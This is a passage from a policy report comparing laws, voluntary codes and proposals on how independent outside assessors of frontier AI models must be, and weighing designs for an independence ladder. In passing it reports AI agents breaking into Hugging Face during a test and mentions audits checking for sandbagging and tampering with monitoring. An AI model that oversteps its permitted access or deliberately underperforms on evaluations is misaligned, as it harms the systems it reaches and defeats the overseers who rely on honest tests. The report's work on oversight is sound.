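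Publication rights give evaluators some protection. If METR publicly objected to a redaction, Anthropic would have trouble ending the arrangement quietly. This protection is strongest for a well-known evaluator with its own donors, and much weaker for a company that depends on the developer for income. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its evaluation work, and Accenture separately has a business relationship with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to companies. Anthropic says funding for evaluations should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

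Goodfire has the least independent task of OpenAI's four outside assessors because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thought its role looked a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

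## What laws, codes and voluntary accords require of outside assessors

Anthropic and OpenAI still decide almost entirely for themselves whether to let in an outside evaluator. By December 2026, Illinois was the only American state that had enacted a compulsory outside audit of frontier developers, and it doesn't start until 2028. The European Union has a voluntary code whose signatories agree to use outside evaluators, with exceptions. Other laws, bills and pledges mention outside assessors, but none requires a more independent assessor as a model's capability tier rises.

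### General-purpose models in the European Union

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting that condition. It may argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission decides, and can also designate models below the threshold. A public authority therefore controls the classification, which isn't the case under any developer's own framework. But the Act has only one class of systemic risk, so the developer of a model just over the threshold has the same duties as the developer of the most dangerous model on the market.

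Since August 2025, those developers have had to evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods, attack them to find weaknesses, and assess and reduce the risks. The Act doesn't require them to involve outsiders, though its non-binding preamble lists internal or independent external testing as options. NPR reported that the Act recommends outside evaluators without requiring them, while Koivula and Tlaie (2025) wrote in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that the Code of Practice sets out when independent assessments are required. The two accounts are compatible because the Act is the law, and the Code is a document that developers can sign to show that they comply with it.

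The Code appeared in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which contains the rules on evaluators. A company that doesn't sign must show compliance another way. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Under the Safety and Security chapter, qualified independent evaluators must test a model for each systemic risk, in addition to the developer's own tests. The risks include weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyber offense and harmful manipulation. A signatory may do without the outsiders in two cases:

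- The model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that has already been through a full risk assessment. The new model must score no higher on the relevant benchmarks, and the developer must know of no difference in design or safeguards that would raise the risk.
- The developer looked early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found none. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

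The exception for similar models is the closest any current instrument comes to linking outside assessment to capability. A small, cheap version of an existing model will often qualify, while a clearly more capable model will not. But the developer makes the comparison, using benchmark scores that may understate the new model's capability. The developer must justify skipping outside assessment in a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, so an official can at least question the decision. The other exception is also realistic, because METR and its peers are small.

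The Code defines independent evaluators as people or organizations that do not depend on the developer financially, operationally or for management, and that reach their conclusions free of its control. This resembles IEC's independent organization, but the Code doesn't say when a fee or favor creates dependence. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, reports that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. The investigation also relied on a model from the same family as the agents under investigation. METR could hardly have read 1,300 long transcripts without such help, but an assessor with separate management and resources wouldn't need the developer to supply its main tool.

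The Act also lets the Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can do this when the developer's documents are insufficient, or to investigate systemic risk after a warning from its scientific panel. The developer neither chooses nor pays the evaluator, and the Commission can then restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. However, the Commission isn't obliged to evaluate any particular model.

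### Notified bodies and self-assessment for high-risk systems

The Act has separate rules for "high-risk" AI systems, which it defines by their use. These rules do vary how independent the assessor must be, so they show how EU lawmakers approached the problem when they had more than one option.

The EU AI Act lists eight areas of use as high-risk: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice. In all but biometrics, the provider assesses its own system. For example, a company that sells software for ranking job applicants checks its quality management and technical documents against the Act, then declares that the system conforms.

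If a provider of biometric systems, such as software that identifies people by their faces, has fully applied the European standards written for the Act, it may choose between self-assessment and a notified body, the kind of private certifier that also assesses medical devices. If it hasn't fully applied the standards, or none exist, it must use a notified body. Similarly, IEC 61508 lists a lack of standardized design features among the reasons to choose a more independent assessor. For AI inside products that already have their own safety laws, those laws usually determine who assesses it.

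A notified body must be independent of the provider, the provider's competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system, although the provider selects the body and pays its fees.

The Act requires no outside assessor for software used in asylum decisions or police investigations, which is odd. The practical reason in its preamble is that few certifiers have experience with AI. The Commission may later extend the notified-body requirement to the seven other areas, after considering how well self-assessment has worked and whether enough qualified bodies exist. Lawmakers therefore based the independence requirement partly on the supply of assessors, which is a worse guide to danger than IEC's consequence categories but may be the only workable one at first.

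A provider whose product falls in one of the eight areas can also decide for itself that the product poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task, and so exempt it from the high-risk rules. The provider must document its reasons but doesn't need prior approval. Systems that profile individuals can't use this exemption.

An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed all of this, partly because the standards were late. The rules for the eight areas now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028.

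### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Those that also have more than $500 million in yearly revenue have the heaviest duties, including publishing a safety framework and following it. The framework must describe how the company uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and safeguards, and the report on each new model must state how far outside evaluators were involved. A company could probably satisfy both requirements by stating that it used outside evaluators only where it saw fit.

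Under SB 53, a developer that materially changes its framework, including its thresholds, must publish its justification within 30 days, but it doesn't need anyone's approval. According to the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025), the law also provides for incident reports, whistleblower protection and civil penalties. It requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law every year, which gives California a regular occasion to reconsider audits.

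New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers much the same companies. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) calls the California, New York and Illinois statutes very similar, except that Illinois requires an audit. New York's law requires no audit and, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), has no whistleblower provisions.

In 2026, California passed two laws on outside assessors, neither of which requires developers to hire one. SB 813, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, creates a voluntary framework, according to the office of its sponsor, Senator Jerry McNerney. The state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to certify independent verification organizations, private bodies that assess AI models and systems. AB 1405 sets up a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity,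 CIO Dive reports.

An earlier version of SB 813 contained something closer to grades. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, a new state commission would have written minimum standards for complying with California law and advanced standards for systems that go substantially beyond it. The commission would also have set criteria for promoting qualified auditors to verification organizations. Which standard applied would have depended on whether the developer aimed to exceed the law, regardless of how dangerous its model was.

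The registry and certification may still matter a good deal, because a future law requiring outside assessment would have to define who counts as an assessor, and California will have a list. European lawmakers had no such list when they left most high-risk systems to self-assessment.

### The compulsory audit in Illinois

Illinois enacted SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in July 2026. It covers developers that use more than 10²⁶ training operations, including later fine-tuning, and that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, including affiliates' revenue. From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after first qualifying if that is later, each developer must hire a third party to conduct an independent audit every year.

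The conditions on the auditor are fairly specific:

- Neither party may have a financial interest in the other.
- The developer may pay the auditor, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the findings.
- The auditor needs proven competence, including experience of employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier safety.
- The report must name everyone who worked on it, describe any conflicts of interest and carry the lead auditor's signature.

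The Gujarat auditors could have met the financial conditions, because the plants' power over them came from choosing whom to hire. Illinois also lets the developer choose its auditor, and it doesn't limit how many years the same auditor may return or how much of the auditor's income may come from one client.

The audit tests compliance with the part of the act that requires a framework, reports and truthful statements. In functional safety terms, it is an audit rather than an assessment. If a developer's framework leaves the choice of tier to two executives, as Anthropic's does, the auditor can confirm that they made the choice, but the company passes on that point even if they chose wrongly. The auditor must also assess internal controls in detail, including whether senior staff have real authority, and may recommend improvements. This could expose a weak process but wouldn't measure what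 a model can do.

The auditor gets all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the company published, but the developer may insist that the auditor work on its premises and restrict note-taking and copying. The developer must publish a redacted version of the report within 30 days. State officials can ask for the report, but under the text they get only the redacted version.

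Illinois protects employees who handle critical safety risks if they report a substantial danger or a violation to state or federal authorities, their superiors or certain colleagues. The auditor isn't on that list, so employees who speak candidly to the auditor have to rely on other laws or on their employer choosing not to retaliate.

A developer that skips the audit or breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for each later violation. The first penalty is at most 0.2% of yearly revenue for the smallest company covered, so the publicity of a failed audit would probably do more harm.

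### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, goes further than any enacted law. It classifies developers that exceed 10²⁶ training operations by their finances over the previous 36 months. A "large" developer has more than $50 million in revenue and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A "very large" one has more than $5 billion in revenue and has spent at least $10 billion.

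The federal version requires large developers to have a yearly compliance audit under nearly the same rules as in Illinois, but it also gives auditors access to personnel and systems. Very large developers must also retain an independent verification organization licensed by the Commerce Department. This organization judges whether the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards are adequate, which makes its work an assessment in the IEC sense. The assessment covers even models the developer uses only internally.

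To get a license, the organization must show that it is independent of the whole AI industry, including in its funding, and submit its methods for approval. The bill therefore requires more independence for larger developers. A large developer needs an auditor with no financial interest in that company, and a very large developer also needs a verifier that the government has found independent of the industry.

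The bill's revenue and spending thresholds can put the stricter check on the less dangerous model. A company with $3 billion in revenue over three years whose newest model reaches the most dangerous cyber tier would need only the compliance audit, however much it has spent. A competitor with $6 billion in revenue and $11 billion in spending would need a licensed verifier even if all its models fell below every dangerous tier. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the bill as "risk-based", with requirements that vary by the size of the developer, but a developer's size is not the same as the risk its models pose.

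The verifier decides how often to report based on the severity and development of the catastrophic risks, but must report at least every six months, the same interval that the American mining recommendations set for their highest level. If a new model capability invalidates an earlier favorable finding, the verifier must report again within seven days.

Each report goes to the developer and the Commerce Department at the same time, so the developer can't soften it first. The developer has 14 days to describe its corrective actions, and the verifier then has seven days to give its opinion on whether they are enough. If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary may suspend the model's development, internal use or release.

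The bill also tries to deter verifiers from being lenient. The department must revoke a verifier's license if a model it verified turns out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer ignored. In Gujarat, the incentives favored leniency until the researchers changed them. But the bill also makes verifiers immune from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, and very large developers still select their own verifier.

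The verifier applies a loose standard. Risk is acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh it, given the size and probability of each. Two honest verifiers could weigh a model's future medical benefits against the chance of a pandemic and reach opposite conclusions.

The bill, H.R. 9925, went to committee on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), and the House hasn't passed it. It expires with the current Congress on 3 January 2027 and would then need to be reintroduced. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that its Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, is reworking it and may proceed without its Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte. Her version would add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. An audit triggered by recursive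 self-improvement would be the first in American law to depend on what AI systems can do. It would also raise the question of who decides that a company has reached that point.

### The White House accord and rival proposals

At the White House on 29 September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed an accord that no court can enforce. They pledged to monitor their systems' capabilities and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess safety practices. Because of the "or", a company could comply by hiring a firm that reviews procedures but never tests a model.

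The government's own testing is also voluntary for developers. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, an executive order of 2 June directs agencies to set up a framework that lets developers give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The order rules out compulsory licensing or preclearance.

A bill introduced on 10 November by Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler would make such reviews compulsory, with the National Security Agency as the assessor. The agency would have 30 days to examine a model before release, with a possible 30-day extension, and the developer would generally have to follow its recommendations to release the model. The developer could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. Gottheimer argues that private evaluators lack the capacity and security clearances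 to replace a government review. He has a point about weapons-related abilities, since some of the comparison data is classified.

Anthropic has circulated a draft bill, which Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarizes. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review the largest developers and their models and report imminent risks within 72 hours. Only a federal judge could block a model, at the department's request. The draft would also override some state laws on outside evaluation, so it might replace the Illinois audit for the companies it covers.

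Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules* expects Senator Maria Cantwell, likely the next chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, to press for independent audits before release. But most bills would need 60 votes in the Senate and President Trump's signature, and his administration has opposed binding safety mandates.

### Revenue, computing power and capability

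The table sets out each instrument's position in December 2026.

| Instrument | Trigger | Outside assessor | Test of independence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Optional, but the Commission can appoint experts | Experts chosen by the Commission | In force since August 2025 |
| EU Code of Practice | Same, for signatories | Required, with two exceptions | No financial, operational or management dependence | In use, voluntary |
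| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Intended use | Notified body for some, self-assessment for most | Independent of provider, competitors and interested parties | From December 2027 and August 2028 |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations and over $500 million a year | Optional, with disclosure | None | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Much the same as SB 53 | Optional | None | From January 2027 |
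| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Developer's choice | Optional | State certification and registry standards | Signed; certification due by January 2028 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10²⁶ operations and over $500 million a year | Yearly compliance audit | No financial interest, fee not tied to findings | Audits from January 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act, large developers | 10²⁶ operations, over $50 million revenue and $1 billion spending in 36 months | Yearly compliance audit | Same as Illinois | Bill in committee |
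| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | 10²⁶ operations, over $5 billion revenue and $10 billion spending in 36 months | The audit, plus a licensed verifier at least every six months | Government finding of independence from the AI industry | Bill in committee |
| White House accord | Signature | Pledged | None that anyone can enforce | Voluntary since September 2026 |

Revenue and computing power have an advantage as triggers because a developer can't avoid either by running a weak test or placing its model in too low a tier. Accountants can establish a company's revenue, and engineers can estimate its computing power from the number of chips and the training time.

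But both measures drift away from danger over time. Suppose algorithms become three times as efficient every year, the rate in Anthropic's own illustration of a normal year. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would then need far fewer in two years:

10²⁶ ÷ 3² ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁵

The later model would be just as capable, but well below the American thresholds and barely above the European one. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department raise the Act's computing threshold but not lower it. The American revenue thresholds have a similar weakness, because a well-funded company that sells nothing can train a dangerous model without reaching any of them.

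Triggers based on size also make sense only if the same audit suits every company above the threshold. A yearly audit of procedures may be enough for a developer whose models are far from every dangerous tier, but a developer whose model has just reached the top tier needs someone to examine the model and its safeguards before release. None of the enacted laws makes that distinction.

No enacted law takes the choice of a routine assessor away from the company. Koivula and Tlaie proposed in 2025 that developers pay about 0.05% of their AI capital spending, then roughly $10 million to $50 million each, into a common fund that would select and pay the assessors. Assessors would also rotate between companies after a set period. The arrangement would resemble the central payments in Gujarat and could work alongside any of the triggers in the table.

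## Which independence ladder would fit frontier models

Current laws use revenue and computing power as triggers, but these are poor measures of danger, so an independence ladder for frontier models needs a different basis. Five designs are worth comparing. They differ in what determines the rung and in how easily a developer can influence it.

### Five designs

The tier ladder is the simplest. It copies IEC's grid but replaces the SIL with the developer's own capability tier. Under OpenAI's tiers, a High model might need an assessor as independent as the one for SIL 3, and a Critical model might need the independence set for SIL 4. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases for frontier AI, suggests developers' levels as a potential analogue of SILs, though it also mentions long-standing reservations about SILs. The problem with this ladder is that a developer that sets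 the tier too low also gets a less independent assessor.

The consequence ladder borrows IEC's other table, which sets the assessor's independence by the harm that would follow if the protection failed when needed. For a model, the harm is judged as if every refusal, filter and monitor failed at once. If thousands of people could credibly die, the model is in category D, the highest, and an independent organization must assess it whatever tier the developer chose. A developer can argue that a disaster isn't credible, but it can't lower the category by pointing to good safeguards. The ladder's main fault is that it barely distinguishes between frontier models. A slightly faster version of a model that can help build biological weapons stays in category D and needs the same level of independent assessment as the original.

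ISO 26262 requires its highest grade of independence, I3, for the review of every hazard analysis, which assigns the ASIL. The ASIL then sets the grade for the later assessment. Under the same pattern for AI, an I3 reviewer would check the tier of every new model, including one that the developer considers harmless, and the tier would determine who assesses the safeguards. One plausible mapping treats a High model like ASIL C, which requires an assessor from another team (I2), and a Critical model like ASIL D, which requires I3.

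I3 accepts assessors from a separate department of the same company, so some authors want classification done by someone more independent of the developer. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for grading access to AI systems, compares three ways to assign tiers. Developers can assign them, which is fast but unverified, or regulators can write thresholds into law, which is authoritative but slow and coarse. The paper favors the third way, in which an independent evaluation body, such as a national AI safety institute, certifies each assignment against published tests.

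Brundage and colleagues grade the audit itself, through four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that state how much confidence its conclusions deserve.

Under public approval, an authority would have to agree before a top-tier model is released. The other designs leave that decision with the company. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) points to American drug regulation. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees that fund the Food and Drug Administration's review of their trials, and the agency decides whether a drug is safe enough for the public.

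| Design | What sets the rung | What increases up the ladder | What the rung measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tier ladder | The tier the developer assigns | The assessor's distance from the developer | The developer's own view of the danger |
| Consequence ladder | The worst credible harm if safeguards fail | The assessor's distance | The size of the possible harm, but not its likelihood |
| ISO pattern | Nothing for classification, the confirmed tier for the rest | The distance of the safeguards' assessor | Danger, after an independent check |
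| Assurance levels | Whoever commissions or mandates the audit | Access, time and skepticism | How much the audit can establish |
| Public approval | Arrival at the top tier | Who holds the release decision | The power to stop a release |

### The AI Assurance Levels

An AAL describes an audit, not the model, so an AAL-3 audit could conclude with great confidence that a company's safeguards are terrible. The cost figures below are rough estimates that Brundage and colleagues published in January 2026.

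| Level and confidence | Duration | Access | What the auditors still take on trust | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Use of several model versions from outside, with safety filters on or off, and some internal documents | Most of what the company tells them | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | A partial view inside key systems, test logs, unredacted safety cases, interviews across departments | That their samples are representative and nobody is deceiving them | $1 million or more |
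| AAL-3, high | Several years | Everything, including training data and internal messages about safety | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Everything, plus tamper-evident records and inspections at short notice | Very little | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, a small team runs its own tests. After three weeks, it might report that it found no evidence that the model reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack. The team would miss abilities that only sophisticated elicitation reveals, and it would learn little about the company's other models.

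AAL-2 auditors repeat a sample of the developer's tests, attack the safeguards, look for sandbagging and check that the model they examined is the one customers use. They can catch sloppiness and selective reporting, but probably not a training run the developer hides.

At AAL-3, auditors may examine any system or decision and watch major decisions as they happen. The remaining danger is sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself. At AAL-4, auditors would assume that the company is trying to cheat. They would inspect hardware and pay rewards to whistleblowers, and several independently selected teams would work in parallel. Brundage and colleagues intend AAL-4 for uses such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China. They considered AAL-1 achievable immediately and expected AAL-2 to be ready by mid-2026. They called AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4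 infeasible for now.

Most of this year's outside evaluations fall at the lower end of the scale. SecureBio's four business days with Astra are short even for AAL-1. METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic were closer to AAL-2 in access and length, though METR covered only the risks from automated research.

The assurance levels also contain rules on independence, mostly about money and careers. AAL-1 requires ordinary disclosure of conflicts of interest. AAL-2 adds cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and auditors shouldn't depend on one client for their income. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company must pay for the audit. The required organizational distance hardly changes between levels, because Brundage and colleagues don't count a company's internal auditors as independent at any level. A separately managed safety division could therefore assess a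 SIL 4 system under IEC 61508 but couldn't carry out even an AAL-1 audit.

An assessor can be strong on distance and weak on depth, or the reverse. Boeing's representatives knew the 737 MAX in detail but worked for its manufacturer. SecureBio was a separate organization but had too little time. An assessor can therefore satisfy a ladder that grades only one of the two while being poor on the other.

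Brundage and colleagues leave open which models need which level. For now they suggest AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI, and they want the leading companies to reach AAL-2 soon. They count a model as frontier if its performance on general benchmarks is within a year of the best models, so the classification doesn't depend on the developer's own tiers. But they concede that a specialized model, such as one trained on certain kinds of data, could score poorly on those benchmarks and still be dangerous.

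### Proposals that grade something else

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) describes three versions of an outside review that checks whether a company follows its own framework. In the minimalist version, one of the Big Four accounting firms reads public documents and organization charts, and the company announces only that a review took place. In the comprehensive version, the accountants work with specialists, look at technical systems, and turn the framework into a list of specific controls. The company publishes a summary every 12 months and delays certain actions until it complies in key areas.

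These versions differ in how thoroughly outsiders check a company's promises, and the company chooses which version to use. Even the comprehensive review would pass a developer that followed its procedure but put a model in the wrong tier. Homewood and colleagues acknowledge this when they distinguish compliance from adequacy, and they warn that reviewing vague commitments may become a box-ticking exercise.

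Any independence ladder could draw on the comparison of possible reviewers by Homewood and colleagues, who rated six kinds of firm on five criteria. No kind scored high on all five. Accounting firms know compliance work but have little expertise in frontier AI, while evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research have that expertise but little experience of compliance work. Homewood and colleagues therefore suggest combining firms, though this complicates contracts and makes it less clear who answers for a mistake.

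Kalkar and colleagues want a system's use to determine whether it needs an independent evaluator. The same model might need one to screen job applicants but not to draft emails. That makes sense for everyday harms, their main concern. It fits the dangerous capability tiers less well, because harm can occur before public deployment, as it did when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test.

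### Which rung the novelty factors select

IEC 61508 has a stricter alternative, HR2, for unfamiliar designs. IEC's draft lists five factors that favor it, and a developer could contest some of them.

| Factor | The developer's case for the lower rung | The case for HR2 |
|---|---|---|
| Little experience with similar designs | The company has trained many models of the same general kind | It has never had to contain a model this capable |
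| Complexity | None that is convincing | Nobody can read a model's weights and list what it will do |
| Novelty of the design | A new version may add only some further training | Further training can produce abilities that nobody specified |
| Novelty of the technology | Language models have been in wide use for years | Monitors that read a model's reasoning have a short record |
| Few standardized features | Developers share many methods | No accepted standard says which safeguards are enough |

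The factors clearly favor HR2 for a new flagship model. No industry standard determines the choice for AI, so the draft would require a developer that chose HR1 to record its reasons.

The switch would not change who assesses a model that could contribute to thousands of deaths, because category D already requires an independent organization. It would matter for models a step below the frontier, where several deaths are credible and the developer would otherwise use its own safety department.

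Even after the switch, IEC's concession to large companies lets a separately managed internal division count as an organization. This fits poorly with the reason for HR2. If the danger is an assumption that everyone in the company shares, a division staffed by former members of the development teams will probably share it too.

### One release under three designs

Suppose a developer uses OpenAI's tiers and has trained a model that finds unknown flaws in well-defended systems but usually needs a person's help to turn them into working attacks. Its staff rate the model High, close to Critical. The company wants to release the model in eight weeks and plans to update it two months later with further training and access to new tools.

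| Step | Consequence ladder | ISO pattern | Assurance levels, at AAL-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who classifies the model? | Staff propose a tier, and an independent organization assesses the hazard analysis | Staff propose a tier, and an I3 reviewer checks it | The developer, while auditors repeat some tests and add their own |
| Who assesses the safeguards? | The same kind of organization | Another team if the model is High, an I3 assessor if it is Critical | Outside auditors, who check most or all of the safety case |
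| Who decides on release? | The developer, after a recommendation | A named person at the developer, who isn't the assessor | The developer |
| When is reassessment due after the update? | Before the changed model creates a hazard, with no fixed interval | After an I3 review of the impact analysis, for whatever the update affects | When the update breaks a condition of the audit's conclusion |

Under the consequence ladder, an assessment in the eight weeks before release comes too late. IEC's draft requires an assessment before the hazard exists, and a model that can attack computer systems is hazardous once staff connect it to tools, so the assessors would have to start during training. They could recommend qualified acceptance, for example release only to vetted customers, but the developer could ignore the recommendation unless a law or contract made it binding.

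The ISO pattern depends heavily on whoever reviews the tier. Suppose a developer rates a model High, but the reviewer fine-tunes it for two weeks and finds that it now completes attacks alone. The model becomes Critical, and an I3 assessor has to examine its safeguards. If the reviewer instead agrees with High, another team at the developer examines them, although the model is almost as dangerous. The pattern's weakness is that so much depends on the line between High and Critical. ISO's advice to choose the higher class when there is reasonable doubt would help, particularly if the reviewer decides what counts as doubt.

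The ISO pattern handles the update best because I3 review also covers the impact analysis, in which a company classifies the change. The model's reviewer would see the new tools and could reject a claim that nothing important had changed. Developers have an incentive to describe updates as minor, so this check may matter nearly as much as the check on the original tier.

An AAL-2 audit takes months, so it would miss the launch unless it began well before the end of training. Its conclusions would depend on stated conditions, such as the model version, the safety settings and how customers access the model. Brundage and colleagues call this live certification. New tools would break the conditions, and the certificate would drop to a lower status until the auditors had reviewed the change. They admit that nobody has agreed how large a change must be to trigger this, which leaves room for the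 dispute that ISO assigns to an independent reviewer.

### Too few competent assessors

Brundage and colleagues estimated in January that dedicated evaluators of frontier AI safety employed perhaps a few hundred people, including government staff. Kalkar and colleagues put the average gap between a leading developer's releases at about two months. A rough calculation shows what that means. If five developers each release six models a year, there are 30 releases. Six assessors working for three months on each would need:

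30 × 6 × 3 = 540 person-months, or 45 people working full time

If outsiders only check the tier and take one month to do it, the figure falls to 15 people. The team size is an assumption based on METR's six embedded staff.

Finding 45 people may be possible, but METR as a whole has fewer than 50, and each model needs specialists in fields such as virology and cyberattack. Among the private designs, the consequence ladder is therefore the most vulnerable to a staff shortage, because it sends nearly every frontier model to an independent organization for the whole assessment. The ISO pattern needs outsiders mainly for classification. This reduces the hours they work more than the expertise they need, because classification still requires drawing out a model's hidden abilities, which is among the hardest skills to hire for. The tier ladder would be easy to staff, but only because few models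 reach its upper rungs.

Several proposals would increase the supply of assessors. Brundage and colleagues suggest accrediting auditors by specialty, training academic researchers to audit part time, and letting one lead auditor answer for a group of subcontractors. Kalkar and colleagues would test assessors as forensic laboratories do, by giving them cases whose answers the examiners know, mixed into routine work where possible. They also relay a warning that evaluators and developers' staff share so many friends and ideas that they form a monoculture. Adding assessors from the same circle would reduce each assessor's workload but add little independence.

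The assurance levels work best when auditors are scarce, because a company can start at AAL-1 and move up. Brundage and colleagues warn that demand beyond capacity encourages auditors to cut corners. An approving agency would face the worst shortage, because it would have to compete with AI companies for staff while paying government salaries. For a related body that would oversee auditors, Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit with government-approved standards and private-sector salaries.

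### Secrecy and security

Every outsider with access is a possible source of leaks. Homewood and colleagues cite research that counted 247 security incidents caused by third parties at listed companies between 2000 and 2020. For a frontier developer, the worst case is the theft of a model's weights, which would let the thief run the model without safeguards.

The security objection grows as auditors get deeper access. AAL-1 auditors mostly use the model through an interface and never hold the weights, whereas AAL-3 auditors could see everything, so an attacker would gain a great deal by compromising one of them. Other industries manage similar risks with supervised reading rooms, logs of every file an auditor opens, and separate teams that each see only part of the material. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have also tried software that lets an evaluator test a model while each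 side's secrets stay hidden from the other, though only on small systems that aren't in commercial use.

It is harder to tell whether a company is withholding information to protect a real secret or to avoid embarrassment. Kalkar and colleagues propose an arbitration authority with the final say on access, and would let assessors report "insufficient evidence" as a valid finding so that a company couldn't pass by withholding documents. Financial auditors already draw a similar adverse conclusion when a client refuses access without good reason, and Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to do the same.

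The ISO pattern avoids this objection entirely if an internal I3 department does the assessment, but then no outsider reviews the work. Approval by a public authority is the strongest design where the evidence is classified, as with some weapons data, because government staff can hold the necessary clearances. The tier and consequence ladders can use the same controls as any audit, or assign the top rung to an internal organization.

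### Speed of release

With a release every two months, an assessment that takes three months finishes after the next model is out. An annual compliance review of the kind Homewood and colleagues describe would cover about six releases. The consequence ladder is too slow if each release gets a full assessment from scratch. Public approval on the timetable of the Gottheimer and Lawler bill is also too slow, since a review of up to 60 days could take the whole interval between models.

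The best reply is to assess different things at different frequencies. Brundage and colleagues suggest examining governance and safety culture once or twice a year, reviewing training runs and releases as they happen, and leaving fast-changing settings to automated monitoring. An assessor who already knows the company then has to examine only what is new about a model. Phase-by-phase assessment under IEC 61508 works in much the same way.

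A developer can raise a model's tier at once, so only a claim that the model belongs in a lower tier has to wait for a second opinion. Under the ISO pattern, that wait could be about 20 business days, often the minimum under evaluators' own standard, and it could overlap with the developer's final tests. The developer would lose little time if it gave the reviewer an unfinished version of the model early and the final version for confirmation.

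### Payment by the assessed company

All of IEC's and ISO's grades allow the assessed company to pay the assessor, so the tier ladder, the consequence ladder and the ISO pattern all have the weakness that the Gujarat trial exposed. AAL-3 forbids such payment, but AAL-1 and AAL-2, the levels auditors can reach now, don't.

Pooled funding is the usual proposal, and Kalkar and colleagues describe it in the most detail. A law would require companies to pay fees based on the complexity of their systems. A fund administrator, separate from both companies and assessors, would then invite assessors to submit bids with evaluation plans, and would compare prices only among plans that met the technical requirements. A company couldn't choose its assessor, but could object to one with a documented conflict or missing qualifications. Part of the money would go into a reserve for repeat evaluations, which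 neither the companies nor the original assessor could block.

The administrator would pay assessors for finished stages of work, whatever the result. Paying per fault would give them a reason to exaggerate. In Gujarat, the bonus depended on accuracy, measured by repeated readings. A reserve for repeating assessments could fund a similar bonus for the parts of an AI evaluation that another team can rerun.

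The fund will be reliable only if companies are legally required to pay into it. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions on content, draws on an irrevocable trust that began with $130 million, and Meta has no contracts with the board's members. But the board still relies on Meta to add more money. The American body that oversees the auditors of public companies collects its fees under a statute and can take legal action against a company that doesn't pay.

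Money shouldn't be the obstacle. Thirty AAL-1 audits would cost $9 million to $18 million a year at Brundage and colleagues' estimates. Koivula and Tlaie proposed that each leading company contribute $10 million to $50 million, so five companies would provide at least $50 million.

Rotation and cooling-off periods address threats to independence that a pooled fund can't. Koivula and Tlaie would replace an assessor after a set period, as British rules require for the auditors of listed companies. But each new team would have to learn the company's systems, and rotation conflicts with AAL-3, whose strength comes from years of continuous observation. Replacing the auditors in a group one at a time would be a reasonable compromise.

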